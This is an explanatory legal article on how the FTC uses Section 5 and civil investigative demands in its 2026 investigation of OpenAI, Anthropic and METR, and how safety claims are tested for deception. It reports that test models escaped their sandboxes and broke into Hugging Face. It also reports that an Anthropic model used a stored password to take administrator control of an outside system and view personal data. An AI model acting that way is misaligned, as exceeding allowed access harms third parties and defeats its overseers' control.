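# Section 5 of the FTC Act as the legal basis for the 2026 investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs

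## Section 5 of the FTC Act and the investigation that relies on it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy. Congress created it in 1914 to police competition, and it still shares antitrust work with the Justice Department. It has no criminal powers, but it investigates companies, takes some of them to court or before its own administrative judges, and settles with many more. Most of its consumer cases rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive business practices and leaves the FTC and the courts to decide which practices qualify.

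On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers over risks that their products may pose to consumers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are frontier labs, companies that develop the most capable general AI models. The FTC is relying on a sentence in Section 5 of the FTC Act that Congress last reworded in 1975, not on a new AI statute.

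### What Section 5 outlaws

That sentence is Section 5(a)(1), cited as 15 U.S.C. § 45(a)(1). It declares "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" unlawful when they occur "in or affecting commerce". The next paragraph of the statute directs the FTC to prevent people, partnerships and corporations from engaging in either. It exempts banks, airlines, common carriers and a few other businesses that other agencies regulate, but it does not exempt AI developers.

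The 1914 Act prohibited only unfair methods of competition. Its drafters considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it because, as the House and Senate negotiators explained in their report, there is "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". The law can apply to chatbots today because they chose general wording over a list.

The 1914 wording of Section 5 covered only competition, so the FTC could not act on harm to consumers alone. The Raladam Company sold Marmola, a patent medicine for obesity that contained thyroid extract, and advertised it as safe. The FTC found that Marmola could injure people who took it without a doctor's advice, and ordered the company to change its advertising. In 1931, in *FTC v. Raladam*, the Supreme Court sided with the company because the FTC had shown a danger to buyers but no harm to any competitor. Congress closed this gap in 1938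 with the Wheeler-Lea amendment, which added the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Since then the FTC has been able to protect consumers without first finding an injured competitor. The smaller 1975 change replaced "in commerce" with the wider "in or affecting commerce".

The FTC defines deception as a claim, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices or conduct regarding a product. Under the definition Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One false sentence in an advertisement can be deceptive before it harms anyone, whereas unfairness requires actual or likely injury but no false statement. The FTC does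 not have to prove in either case that the company meant to do wrong.

The FTC had used Section 5 against AI companies before the 2026 investigation came to light. In a leaked July 2023 demand described by Search Engine Journal, the FTC asked whether OpenAI had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices relating to privacy, data security and risks of harm to consumers, particularly harm to their reputations. It sought information going back to June 2020. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) published a list of its AI work, including orders that required companies to have a reasonable basis for claims about the safety, bias and efficacy of AI before making them, and orders that stopped companies from training models on data they had wrongly obtained.

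### From the summer of 2026 to the October demands

The New York Post broke the news on 30 September, and confirmations followed the same day. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation to Axios, as Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. A spokesperson also confirmed it to the Associated Press but declined to add anything, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The first version of ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cited only an unnamed source familiar with the matter. The Washington Post cited a senior agency official, who asked for anonymity because the investigation was not public, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). Although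 the FTC has confirmed that the investigation exists, much of what the press has reported about its scope has no on-the-record confirmation.

Accounts of when it began do not match:

- The New York Post's word was "months", as the Associated Press relayed it.
- CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) put the opening in "this summer".
- Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, placed it before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue.
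- Walker wrote "weeks", but added that the investigation predated a disclosure OpenAI made on 21 July. OpenAI had then admitted that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, a closed computing environment for tests, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Ten weeks separate 21 July from 30 September, so Walker's "weeks" must mean at least ten, and an opening in June or early July would fit all of them. But in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior FTC official said only that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had concerns about the companies before the Hugging Face hack, and that the hack made the issue more urgent. This doesn't show that an investigation was already open before the hack. The FTC has not published an opening date.

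The date the investigation opened gives some evidence of its subject. If the FTC opened it before the Hugging Face break-in, something else prompted it, and advertising or privacy would be reasonable guesses. If only Ferguson's worries predate the break-in, the main subject from the start may have been runaway AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites).

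The official who spoke to Reuters called the investigation industry-wide but named only OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit research group that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. METR's place in the case is unclear. Reuters grouped it with "top AI developers", although it is not a developer, while Capelouto and Gold described it as a safety watchdog under investigation alongside the labs. CBS reported more cautiously that the FTC planned to request information from METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). CBS's account fits the statute best. The FTC can demand information from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, but Section 5 generally reaches only corporations that work for their own profit or their members', so METR is more likely to be a witness than a target.

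News of the investigation came one day after leading technology executives signed an accord at the White House on regulating themselves, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026). President Trump praised the industry's "self-policing" at the signing. Later that day, Vice President Vance suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC still had an enforcement role if companies fell short, according to Raw Story. An investigation under an old statute suits both positions because it lets the administration act against the labs while resisting calls for new AI rules, which Ferguson has also opposed.

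Two weeks later, on Wednesday 14 October, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A civil investigative demand, or CID, is a compulsory order for documents, written answers or testimony, and journalists often call it a civil subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the news, citing one person familiar with the matter. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed to CBS that the agency had subpoenaed both companies to gather information about potential consumer protection violations, but again declined to say more (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, CBS News, 2026).

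On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. This time a spokesperson told Axios directly, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name the people or the companies. As of early December 2026, this is the latest reported step, and the FTC has announced no complaint or settlement.

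Several concurrent lawsuits are easy to confuse with the federal case. Walker reported that Florida's attorney general asked a court on 28 September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, and that a public interest law group sued the company a day later over the Hugging Face breach, alleging an "unfair business practice". *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, the day of the FTC's demands. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. State consumer protection statutes often borrow its wording, so the arguments will be similar, but a win or loss in one of these cases would not decide the FTC's.

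### Three theories and the evidence for each

The FTC has not said publicly what it suspects the companies of doing. Bot Mutiny found no description of specific conduct in the CBS and ABC reports of 30 September. CBS wrote that officials were examining whether the companies' actions violate the FTC Act, and ABC wrote that the investigation concerned alleged unfair or deceptive acts. ABC's phrase is the language of the 1938 amendment, so Section 5 is almost certainly the legal basis.

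The theories are less certain because they come mainly from matching the documents the FTC reportedly wants with the kinds of case Section 5 allows. There are three: that the companies made misleading claims about their products, that they misused personal data, and that their agents did harm by exceeding their tasks. The table gives the reported basis of each.

| Theory | Reported basis | Who stands behind it |
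|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims about safety or ability | The October demands ask for marketing materials | One anonymous source, in Curi |
| Misuse of personal data | The October demands ask for documents on privacy policies | The same anonymous source |
| Harm by agents that exceed their tasks | The October demands ask for documents on security incidents and safeguards; the Hugging Face hack added urgency; Ferguson has spoken of liability for hacks | The same anonymous source; an unnamed senior FTC official, in Reuters; Ferguson himself |

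The reported link between the demands and all three theories comes from one person. Other outlets carried the same list of documents, but CBS News and Stanciuc both credited Axios, so their reports don't independently confirm it. When Curi described the demands again on 26 October, she gave the same categories without attribution. There is still decent reason to trust the list, because the same source said on 15 October that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify, and a spokesperson confirmed eleven days later that it had begun to do so. A person who knew about the testimony probably also knew what was in the demands.

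Harm by agents has the strongest support of the three theories because a named official, FTC head Ferguson, has addressed it. In late September he suggested holding developers liable for the damage if a cybersecurity test they give their agents ends in a hack, Reuters reported. His suggestion does not amount to a claim that Section 5 already makes developers liable, or that a particular company has broken it.

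The evidence that the FTC is looking into misleading claims is its request for marketing materials, which an investigator would certainly ask for to compare a company's promises with its test results. No official has pointed to a particular advertisement or safety statement. The states that sued OpenAI in October alleged that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot, as Curi noted. Nothing reported so far shows that the FTC shares that allegation.

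Misuse of personal data has the least support. Privacy policies appear on the source's list, but no FTC official has mentioned personal data in connection with this investigation, and a 50-page demand can cover a subject simply because the agency's lawyers routinely ask about it. However, privacy and data security were among the main subjects of the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI.

### How the companies have responded

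Walker, the Associated Press and Reuters all asked the two companies for comment on the first day, and none had received a reply by the time they published.

After the October demands, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that safety "remains a top priority" and that the company would "engage constructively with the FTC", in a statement that Stanciuc quoted. In 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the FTC's request had begun with a leak, then said he was confident that OpenAI followed the law and would work with the agency, according to Search Engine Journal. The 2026 statement, as quoted, does not include a claim that the company followed the law. The omission probably isn't significant, since companies under investigation tend to say as little as they can.

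Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the reports of mid-October. Anthropic has commented only to investors, in the form S-1 for its planned sale of shares to the public. Companies must use this registration document to set out the risks to their business. Curi reported that Anthropic warned in it that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. Securities law punishes companies that leave out a material risk, so such a warning is not an admission or a prediction.

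Curi thought the testimony demands of 26 October, which arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, appeared to support the complaint about disproportionate scrutiny. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's executives are the only recipients the FTC has confirmed, but its spokesperson also said that people at other AI companies had received demands, and OpenAI got its document demand on the same day as Anthropic. The FTC may be treating Anthropic more harshly, or it may only have been more willing to talk about Anthropic.

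### Why an investigation is not a finding

The FTC needs little to open an investigation, and opening one does not establish that anyone broke the law. Staff gather evidence, by CID if necessary, and then recommend that the commissioners either act or close the investigation, which the agency can do without announcing it. To file a complaint, the commissioners must vote that they have "reason to believe" a violation has occurred or is occurring, and that a case would serve the public interest. The complaint is still only an accusation. Any finding that the company broke the law comes later, from the FTC after a hearing before an administrative judge or from a federal court, and the company can appeal.

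Most cases never get that far because the company settles. It agrees to a consent order, which binds it to the FTC's terms, usually without admitting wrongdoing. This makes the agency powerful in practice, but it also means courts seldom rule on the FTC's newer theories. The 2026 investigation could easily end in orders that change how frontier labs operate without resolving the legal questions.

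If it does become a contested case, the FTC does not have to win on all three theories. One is enough. The questions come in roughly this order:

1. What documents and testimony can the FTC compel, and on what grounds can a company refuse?
2. Did a company make a claim about safety or ability that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, that was material, and that it could not substantiate?
3. Did it collect, keep or use personal data against its own promises, or in a way that was unfair whatever it had promised?
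4. Did an agent that went beyond its task cause, or threaten, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh?
5. Who answers for what the agent did: the developer, the business that put it to work, or the user who gave the instruction?
6. What can the FTC order a company to do, and can it collect any money?
7. Is Section 5 enough for harms of this kind, or does Congress need to write a new statute?

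## How the FTC compels documents and testimony

Any case against an AI lab will depend largely on records that the lab holds, such as test logs, incident reports and drafts of advertisements. The FTC obtains them with a civil investigative demand (CID), which it must use instead of an ordinary subpoena in consumer protection investigations. Congress set conditions on CIDs in Section 20 of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 57b-1), which it added in 1980, when many members thought the agency had become too aggressive.

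### Issuing a demand

Before FTC staff can send a civil investigative demand (CID), the commissioners must adopt a resolution that sets out the subject of the investigation, and one of them must sign the demand. Some resolutions concern a single company, while others cover a whole subject for years, so staff can investigate new targets without going back to the full Commission.

On 21 November 2023 the commissioners voted 3–0 for a broad resolution on AI. It covers products and services that use AI, and those whose sellers claim they were made with AI or can detect it. The resolution lasts ten years, so it is still in force and is the most likely basis for the 2026 demands. But journalists have not identified which resolution the FTC used, and it may have adopted a new one or relied on one of its standing resolutions on privacy and data security.

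The choice of resolution could matter in court, because judges decide whether a document is relevant by comparing the request with the resolution. A lab could argue that a resolution on AI products and services does not cover a model that never left internal testing. That argument would probably fail, since labs test models to sell them or something built from them, but a resolution written for the 2026 incidents would remove it.

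The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand (CID) if it has "reason to believe" that someone may have material relevant to unfair or deceptive practices, even if it has no reason to believe that the recipient or anyone else broke the law. A CID can require documents, physical objects, written answers and sworn testimony.

Each demand must state the nature of the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably already have an official description of what the FTC suspects. The FTC normally keeps its investigations private, but recipients are generally free to publish what they receive, so either company could clear up much of the uncertainty about the FTC's theories. The description may still be vague, because the FTC's rules treat a copy of the resolution as sufficient notice of the investigation's purpose.

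### Negotiating, and petitioning to quash

A company's lawyers must meet FTC staff within 14 days of receiving a demand, or before the deadline for a formal objection if that comes first. They discuss whose files the company will search, for which dates and with which search terms, and what it will withhold as privileged. Senior staff can narrow the demand or allow more time, and most disputes are resolved at this stage. The commissioners will not consider a formal objection unless this meeting has taken place, and they will usually consider only the issues that the lawyers raised there.

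Under 16 C.F.R. § 2.10, a company formally objects to a demand by petitioning to limit or quash it. The company must file the petition within 20 days of service, or before the compliance date if that is sooner, unless staff extend the deadline. Filing suspends the compliance deadline for the disputed parts. The commissioners then have 40 days to rule.

If the FTC served the first demands on the day it sent them, 14 October 2026, the meetings were due by 28 October and any petition by 3 November. For the testimony demands of 26 October, the petition deadline would have been 16 November, because the twentieth day was a Sunday. Extensions are common, so these dates are only the default.

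Petitions to quash or limit an FTC demand rarely succeed, partly because the Commission both authorizes the demands and rules on the petitions. The FTC also publishes the petitions and its rulings, except for any parts it agrees to keep confidential. Many companies decide not to file for this reason alone, since a petition would reveal an investigation that wasn't public. This matters less for OpenAI and Anthropic because the FTC has already confirmed that it is investigating them, but a petition could still show investors and rival litigants exactly what information the agency wants.

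In 2022, while investigating how Amazon enrolled people in its Prime subscription, the FTC demanded testimony from Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, and Andy Jassy, its chief executive. Amazon petitioned to quash, calling these demands harassment. The commissioners narrowed parts of the requests and gave Amazon more time, but refused to excuse either man. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023. Anthropic's executives could expect a similar answer if their only objection was that they are too senior or too busy.

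### Enforcement in court

If a company refuses to comply with a CID, the FTC must ask a federal district court to order compliance. Only someone who disobeys the court's order risks punishment for contempt.

Courts were once quite protective of companies at this point. In 1924, in *FTC v. American Tobacco*, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a demand for a year's letters and telegrams between tobacco companies and their customers. Justice Holmes wrote that Congress had not clearly authorized "fishing expeditions into private papers". The modern rule comes from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), where salt producers objected to reporting on how they were complying with an earlier FTC order. The Court ruled against them and set three conditions for enforcing a demand:

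- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant.

The Court added that an agency could ask for information even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". An investigator often can't know whether a violation has occurred until the documents arrive, so requiring proof first would defeat the purpose of investigating.

The October demands should pass this test fairly easily. Section 5 applies to companies that sell AI products, and records of security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy are relevant to whether those companies misled or injured consumers. The labs' best objection is probably that the Hugging Face break-in involved unreleased models, which no consumer had bought. But that objection concerns whether the conduct was unfair, which judges usually don't decide until the agency brings a case. They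 will generally refuse to enforce a demand on such grounds only if the agency plainly lacks authority.

Cost is another possible objection, though large companies seldom win on it. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington said a demand is unreasonably burdensome only if it threatens to unduly disrupt or seriously hinder a company's normal operations. Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise around $60 billion before expenses. A company of this size would have a hard time convincing a judge that it can't afford a document search.

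A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from the FTC. An executive can refuse to give answers that might be self-incriminating, but the company itself has no such right. A lab must also hand over relevant trade secrets, including unpublished test results or details of its safeguards, and the FTC must then protect them from public release.

### The demands of October 2026

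The FTC issued its first document demands two weeks after it confirmed the investigation, with little public warning. On the day of the confirmation, Capelouto and Gold reported that the FTC expected to seek information from the companies in the coming weeks, and *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) raised the prospect of testimony.

Curi's anonymous source said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and listed four subjects: security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. CIDs contain long definitions and technical instructions for delivering files, so the length is less alarming than it sounds. The combination of subjects is more informative, because internal records of incidents and safeguards would show what a company's staff knew when it made its marketing claims.

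Anthropic has since disclosed a civil investigative demand (CID) in the registration statement for its share sale, filed on 26 October. The CID seeks material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*. The filing is better evidence than an anonymous source because a company can be liable to investors for false statements in a registration statement.

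The filing supports the source's account of the demand on privacy, safeguards and security. It also makes the personal data theory somewhat more plausible than the press reports alone did, since Anthropic listed both privacy and data protection. Almazora's summary doesn't name marketing, though "consumer protection" could easily include it. Investors still can't tell from Anthropic's description what the FTC thinks the company did wrong.

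Anthropic amended the registration statement in versions dated 2 and 17 November. It must keep the document accurate in every material respect until the share sale, so it would need to include any serious change in the FTC's case, such as a settlement.

The same filing indicates which records the request about security incidents would reach. According to Almazora, Anthropic disclosed that four models had broken out of test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error in cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. One early model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said that it notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. The FTC can check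 this account against the session logs, Anthropic's notices and its correspondence with the testing partner. The agency can also send the partner a separate CID.

The testimony demands came on 26 October, twelve days after the document demands. Investigators often prefer to read a company's documents before they question its leaders, so the short gap may mean that the FTC was in a hurry or wanted a general account of how the company works before going into detail. But staff could have scheduled the testimony itself for weeks after the demands.

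The questioning takes place in private and under oath, normally in a district where the witness lives or does business. The witness may bring a lawyer, who can object for the record but cannot answer for the witness. The FTC can later use the answers in a complaint or at trial. Curi's source said the agency wanted executives to testify about their products. Staff could then ask who approved a safety claim and what that person had read beforehand.

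The FTC's chairman has another way to learn about incidents. According to Stanciuc, Andrew Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group President Trump set up that has told AI companies to report rogue behavior immediately and fix it. These reports are not answers to a CID, and Section 20's safeguards do not automatically apply to them. A lab that reports an incident to the group should probably assume the FTC will hear of it and ask for the underlying records.

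### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

The FTC had already sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in July 2023 for details of its AI technology, products, customers, privacy safeguards and data security, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023). The Washington Post published the document, so the FTC's questions from 2023 are much better known than those it asked in 2026.

Many of the FTC's questions were about false statements. The agency asked what complaints OpenAI had received that ChatGPT had made false or harmful statements about real people, and what the company had done to prevent such statements. It also asked where OpenAI had obtained its training data and how it tested and adjusted its models before release. Other questions concerned a March 2023 software bug that had let some users see the titles of other users' conversations and, in some cases, their payment details.

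The 2026 demands overlap with the 2023 demand on privacy and security. But the 2023 demand concerned a chatbot that produced false text and a website that leaked data, while the 2026 demands concern models that had broken into other organizations' computers. Hamilton reported that an FTC spokesperson would not comment on the 2023 investigation, whereas spokespeople have confirmed each main step of the current one.

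More than three years later, the FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the 2023 investigation. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review investigations begun under the previous administration to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. That review could have ended the OpenAI inquiry, but there is no public evidence that it did. Staff may also have added the earlier material to the new investigation. The 2023 case shows that a long and detailed CID can produce no public result, so the 2026 demands may not lead to one either.

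### Studies under Section 6(b)

The FTC can also compel information without investigating a particular company. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. § 46(b)) allows it to order companies to file reports for a study of an industry. To a company that receives one, such an order can look like a demand issued in an investigation.

| | CID | 6(b) order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence for a possible case | Study of an industry or practice |
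| What the FTC can require | Documents, objects, written answers, sworn testimony | Written reports and answers to specific questions |
| If the recipient refuses | A court order, then contempt | A court order, and daily penalties after a 30-day notice of default |
| Usual public result | A complaint or settlement, or nothing | A report |

In January 2024 the FTC issued 6(b) orders requiring OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to provide information about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It published a staff report a year later.

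In September 2025 the FTC began a study of AI companion chatbots by sending orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic did not receive one. The agency asked how the companies measured and limited harm to children and teenagers, made money from users' engagement, told users and parents about risks, and used personal information from conversations. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders. The FTC probably kept the number of recipients below ten because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires White House approval before an agency puts the same questions to ten or more parties. The law exempts investigations of specific companies from this requirement.

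The FTC described 6(b) studies as having no "specific law enforcement purpose", but this does not give the recipients immunity. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote in a separate statement that the agency should not hesitate to act if later, targeted inquiries showed violations. The FTC had asked the companies how they tested for negative effects before and after releasing a chatbot, and what they claimed in advertising. OpenAI's answers could therefore help staff decide what to request in a CID, even though the study focused on children and the 2026 investigation apparently does not.

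The FTC responded to the incidents of 2026 with CIDs rather than a 6(b) study, which would have been gentler. The CIDs kept open the possibility of a case and gave the FTC the power to question executives under oath.

### METR and the limit on nonprofits

Curi's source expected the FTC to send demands to third-party AI organizations after the first two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is an obvious candidate. It has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes before release, and may have test results, drafts and correspondence that show what the labs knew. A confidentiality agreement with a lab would not by itself excuse METR from producing them.

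METR's nonprofit status would not excuse it from a CID either. Section 20 defines a "person" for CIDs to include associations and other legal entities, and does not require that they seek profit. The profit requirement applies later, if the FTC accuses a corporation of violating Section 5. The agency can then act only if the corporation meets the definition in Section 4 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 44), which covers bodies organized to carry on business for their own profit or that of their members.

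In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court considered how far the words about members' profit extend. The California Dental Association was a nonprofit to which about three quarters of the state's dentists belonged. It restricted how they could advertise prices and quality, and the FTC challenged the restrictions. The association argued that the FTC had no power over a nonprofit. The Court disagreed unanimously on this point, because the association gave its members substantial economic benefits, including insurance, preferential financing, lobbying and marketing, and those members ran dental practices for profit. (It sent the case back on a separate question about competition.)

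METR looks quite different from the dentists' association because the labs it evaluates are not its members. METR also says it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A lab may benefit commercially when an independent group reports that its model is safe, but *California Dental* concerned an organization that served its own members. The FTC would have to extend the decision considerably to treat METR as a business run for the labs' profit.

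The decision would apply more naturally to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on AI safety. Its members sell AI for profit, but whether the Forum gives them enough economic benefit would depend on what it does for them. Nothing reported so far connects the Forum with the investigation.

METR is therefore much more likely to be a witness than a defendant. The FTC is entitled to gather facts about its own jurisdiction, so it could still examine whether METR really operates as a nonprofit, but there is no public sign that it doubts METR's nonprofit status.

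The labs cannot use the same exemption. Anthropic told investors in the November prospectus that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance a public purpose against the "pecuniary interests" of its stockholders. It therefore still carries on business for profit. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, but a for-profit company sells ChatGPT, and the FTC addressed its 2025 order to an operating company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC.

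### How a demand can fail

A demand can fail because no commissioner signed it, because it goes beyond the resolution or because it is too vague. The FTC can usually fix these defects by issuing a corrected demand. An improper motive is more serious because rewriting the demand doesn't remove it.

Accusations of this kind come from both parties. Hours before news of the 2023 OpenAI demand broke, Republicans at a House hearing accused Lina Khan, then the FTC chair, of harassing Twitter after Elon Musk bought it, Hamilton reported. Two years later, with Ferguson as chair, a left-leaning nonprofit persuaded a judge that the FTC was probably punishing it for its journalism.

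Media Matters for America is a nonprofit that monitors conservative media. In November 2023 it reported that major brands' advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on Elon Musk's X (formerly Twitter). Several advertisers left, and X sued Media Matters. In May 2025 the FTC sent Media Matters a civil investigative demand (CID) as part of an investigation into whether groups had illegally coordinated advertising boycotts. The broad demand included material from the organization's litigation with X. Media Matters sued the FTC the next month.

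To win its First Amendment retaliation claim, Media Matters had to show that its speech was protected, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the FTC acted because of that speech. On 15 August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan, of the federal district court in Washington, found that Media Matters was likely to succeed and barred the FTC from enforcing the demand while the case continued. She relied partly on the breadth of the demand and on hostile remarks about Media Matters by people Ferguson had brought into senior posts. She also accepted that Media Matters had already held back from reporting on the FTC out of fear.

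The FTC argued that the lawsuit was premature because a CID has no force until a court enforces it. That argument generally succeeds against ordinary complaints about cost or relevance, but the judge held that this demand was already discouraging speech, so Media Matters did not have to wait. In October 2025 a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend her order during the FTC's appeal. Both rulings were preliminary and did not finally decide whether the FTC had retaliated.

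Anthropic has at least the beginnings of a similar argument. The company warned investors in its IPO filing that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, 2026). Its public statements about the dangers of AI are protected speech. The FTC demanded testimony on the day of Anthropic's investor pitch, which might help to show hostility if evidence emerged that officials chose the date because of the pitch.

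However, causation would be very hard to prove. The FTC could point to real security incidents, some of which Anthropic disclosed, as an ordinary reason to investigate. It also sent its 14 October document demands to both labs. A judge would want more than a warning in a list of investment risks. Officials' statements linking the investigation to Anthropic's views, for example, would be closer to the evidence in *Media Matters*.

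METR might have a stronger claim than either lab if it received a sweeping demand. Like Media Matters, it is a nonprofit that publishes its findings, and the burden of answering could discourage it from publishing more. But it would need evidence that the FTC was targeting it for its publications. A focused request for its test records would look like ordinary evidence-gathering.

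## Testing whether a safety or capability claim is deceptive

FTC lawyers can check a lab's advertisements for claims that its internal test records contradict. They would apply the legal test that the FTC (1983) set out in its Policy Statement on Deception. Two commissioners dissented from the statement, but according to a summary of advertising law from ANA (2025), a trade association for American advertisers, a federal appeals court cited the test with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992).

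The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception defines deception as a material claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone. Good faith is no defense, because a buyer who relies on a false safety claim faces the same risk whether the seller lied or made an honest mistake.

### Express claims, implied claims and omissions

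An express claim states something outright, such as "This detector is 98% accurate". An implied claim is one that consumers infer from the words, pictures and setting. In 1972 the FTC ruled against Firestone, which had advertised "the Safe Tire". Firestone never wrote that its tires were free of defects, but the FTC found that the phrase implied it. About 15% of the tire buyers in a survey understood it that way, and the appeals court that upheld the ruling considered this enough. A lab that calls a model "safe" without further explanation takes a similar risk.

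A true statement can imply a false claim. In the *Kraft* case, the company advertised that it made each slice of its cheese from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium, and the advertisements led viewers to think they were getting all of it.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it took from a 1963 court decision. Fine print may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline. Listerine's maker conceded in its advertisements that the mouthwash could not prevent colds entirely but still promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the concession did not correct the false message. By the same reasoning, a warning under a chat window that the AI can make mistakes would not excuse a specific false claim about its accuracy.

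An omission can also be deceptive, but a company may lawfully leave out information that would have helped its customers. In 1976 the FTC dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked souvenirs in Alaska because nobody had shown that tourists assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. Similarly, a lab that never mentioned a sandbox escape has not necessarily deceived its customers. The FTC would have to identify something the omission made misleading, such as an earlier claim that the lab kept its test models contained. Without such a claim, the FTC would probably need a survey of what customers assumed.

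The FTC treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose. A lab that sold an agent for office work while knowing that it regularly broke into other systems to finish its tasks would therefore be vulnerable to a deception charge, whatever its advertisements promised. Curi reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also echoed the view that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe.

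### Reasonable consumers and material claims

The law protects consumers who interpret a claim reasonably. The FTC observed in a 1963 case that an American baker does not deceive anyone by using the name "Danish pastry," even though some people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. A bank's security engineers would read "isolated environment" as a technical description they could hold the seller to, while a teenager using a chatbot might take it only as reassurance. Both can count as consumers, since the FTC also protects businesses and institutions that buy products.

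The FTC generally ignores puffery, the obvious exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. "Our most exciting model yet" is puffery. But context can turn a boast into a claim. When a seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defense because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated performance claims and made them more believable. The FTC treats opinions much like puffery if the speaker honestly holds them and they don't imply false facts. However, it usually treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people rely on experts. A lab's statement about the safety of its own model would often count as expert opinion.

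The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because companies seldom pay to advertise things that buyers don't care about. It makes the same presumption about claims that significantly involve safety, and often about claims concerning a product's purpose, efficacy or cost. A company can offer evidence to rebut the presumption.

Materiality is harder to prove for the 2026 incidents because they involved unreleased models. Someone who uses Claude to draft letters may not care how Anthropic isolates its test machines, and a break-in at another company does not make the letters worse. The FTC's best answer is that it takes consumers' preferences as given, so if a survey showed that customers would rather buy from a lab that keeps its models contained, the agency would not have to prove that the preference made sense.

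### Substantiation

A company must have a reasonable basis, which lawyers call substantiation, before it makes an objective claim. Tests it runs after the advertisement appears do not meet this requirement, so a company can break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true.

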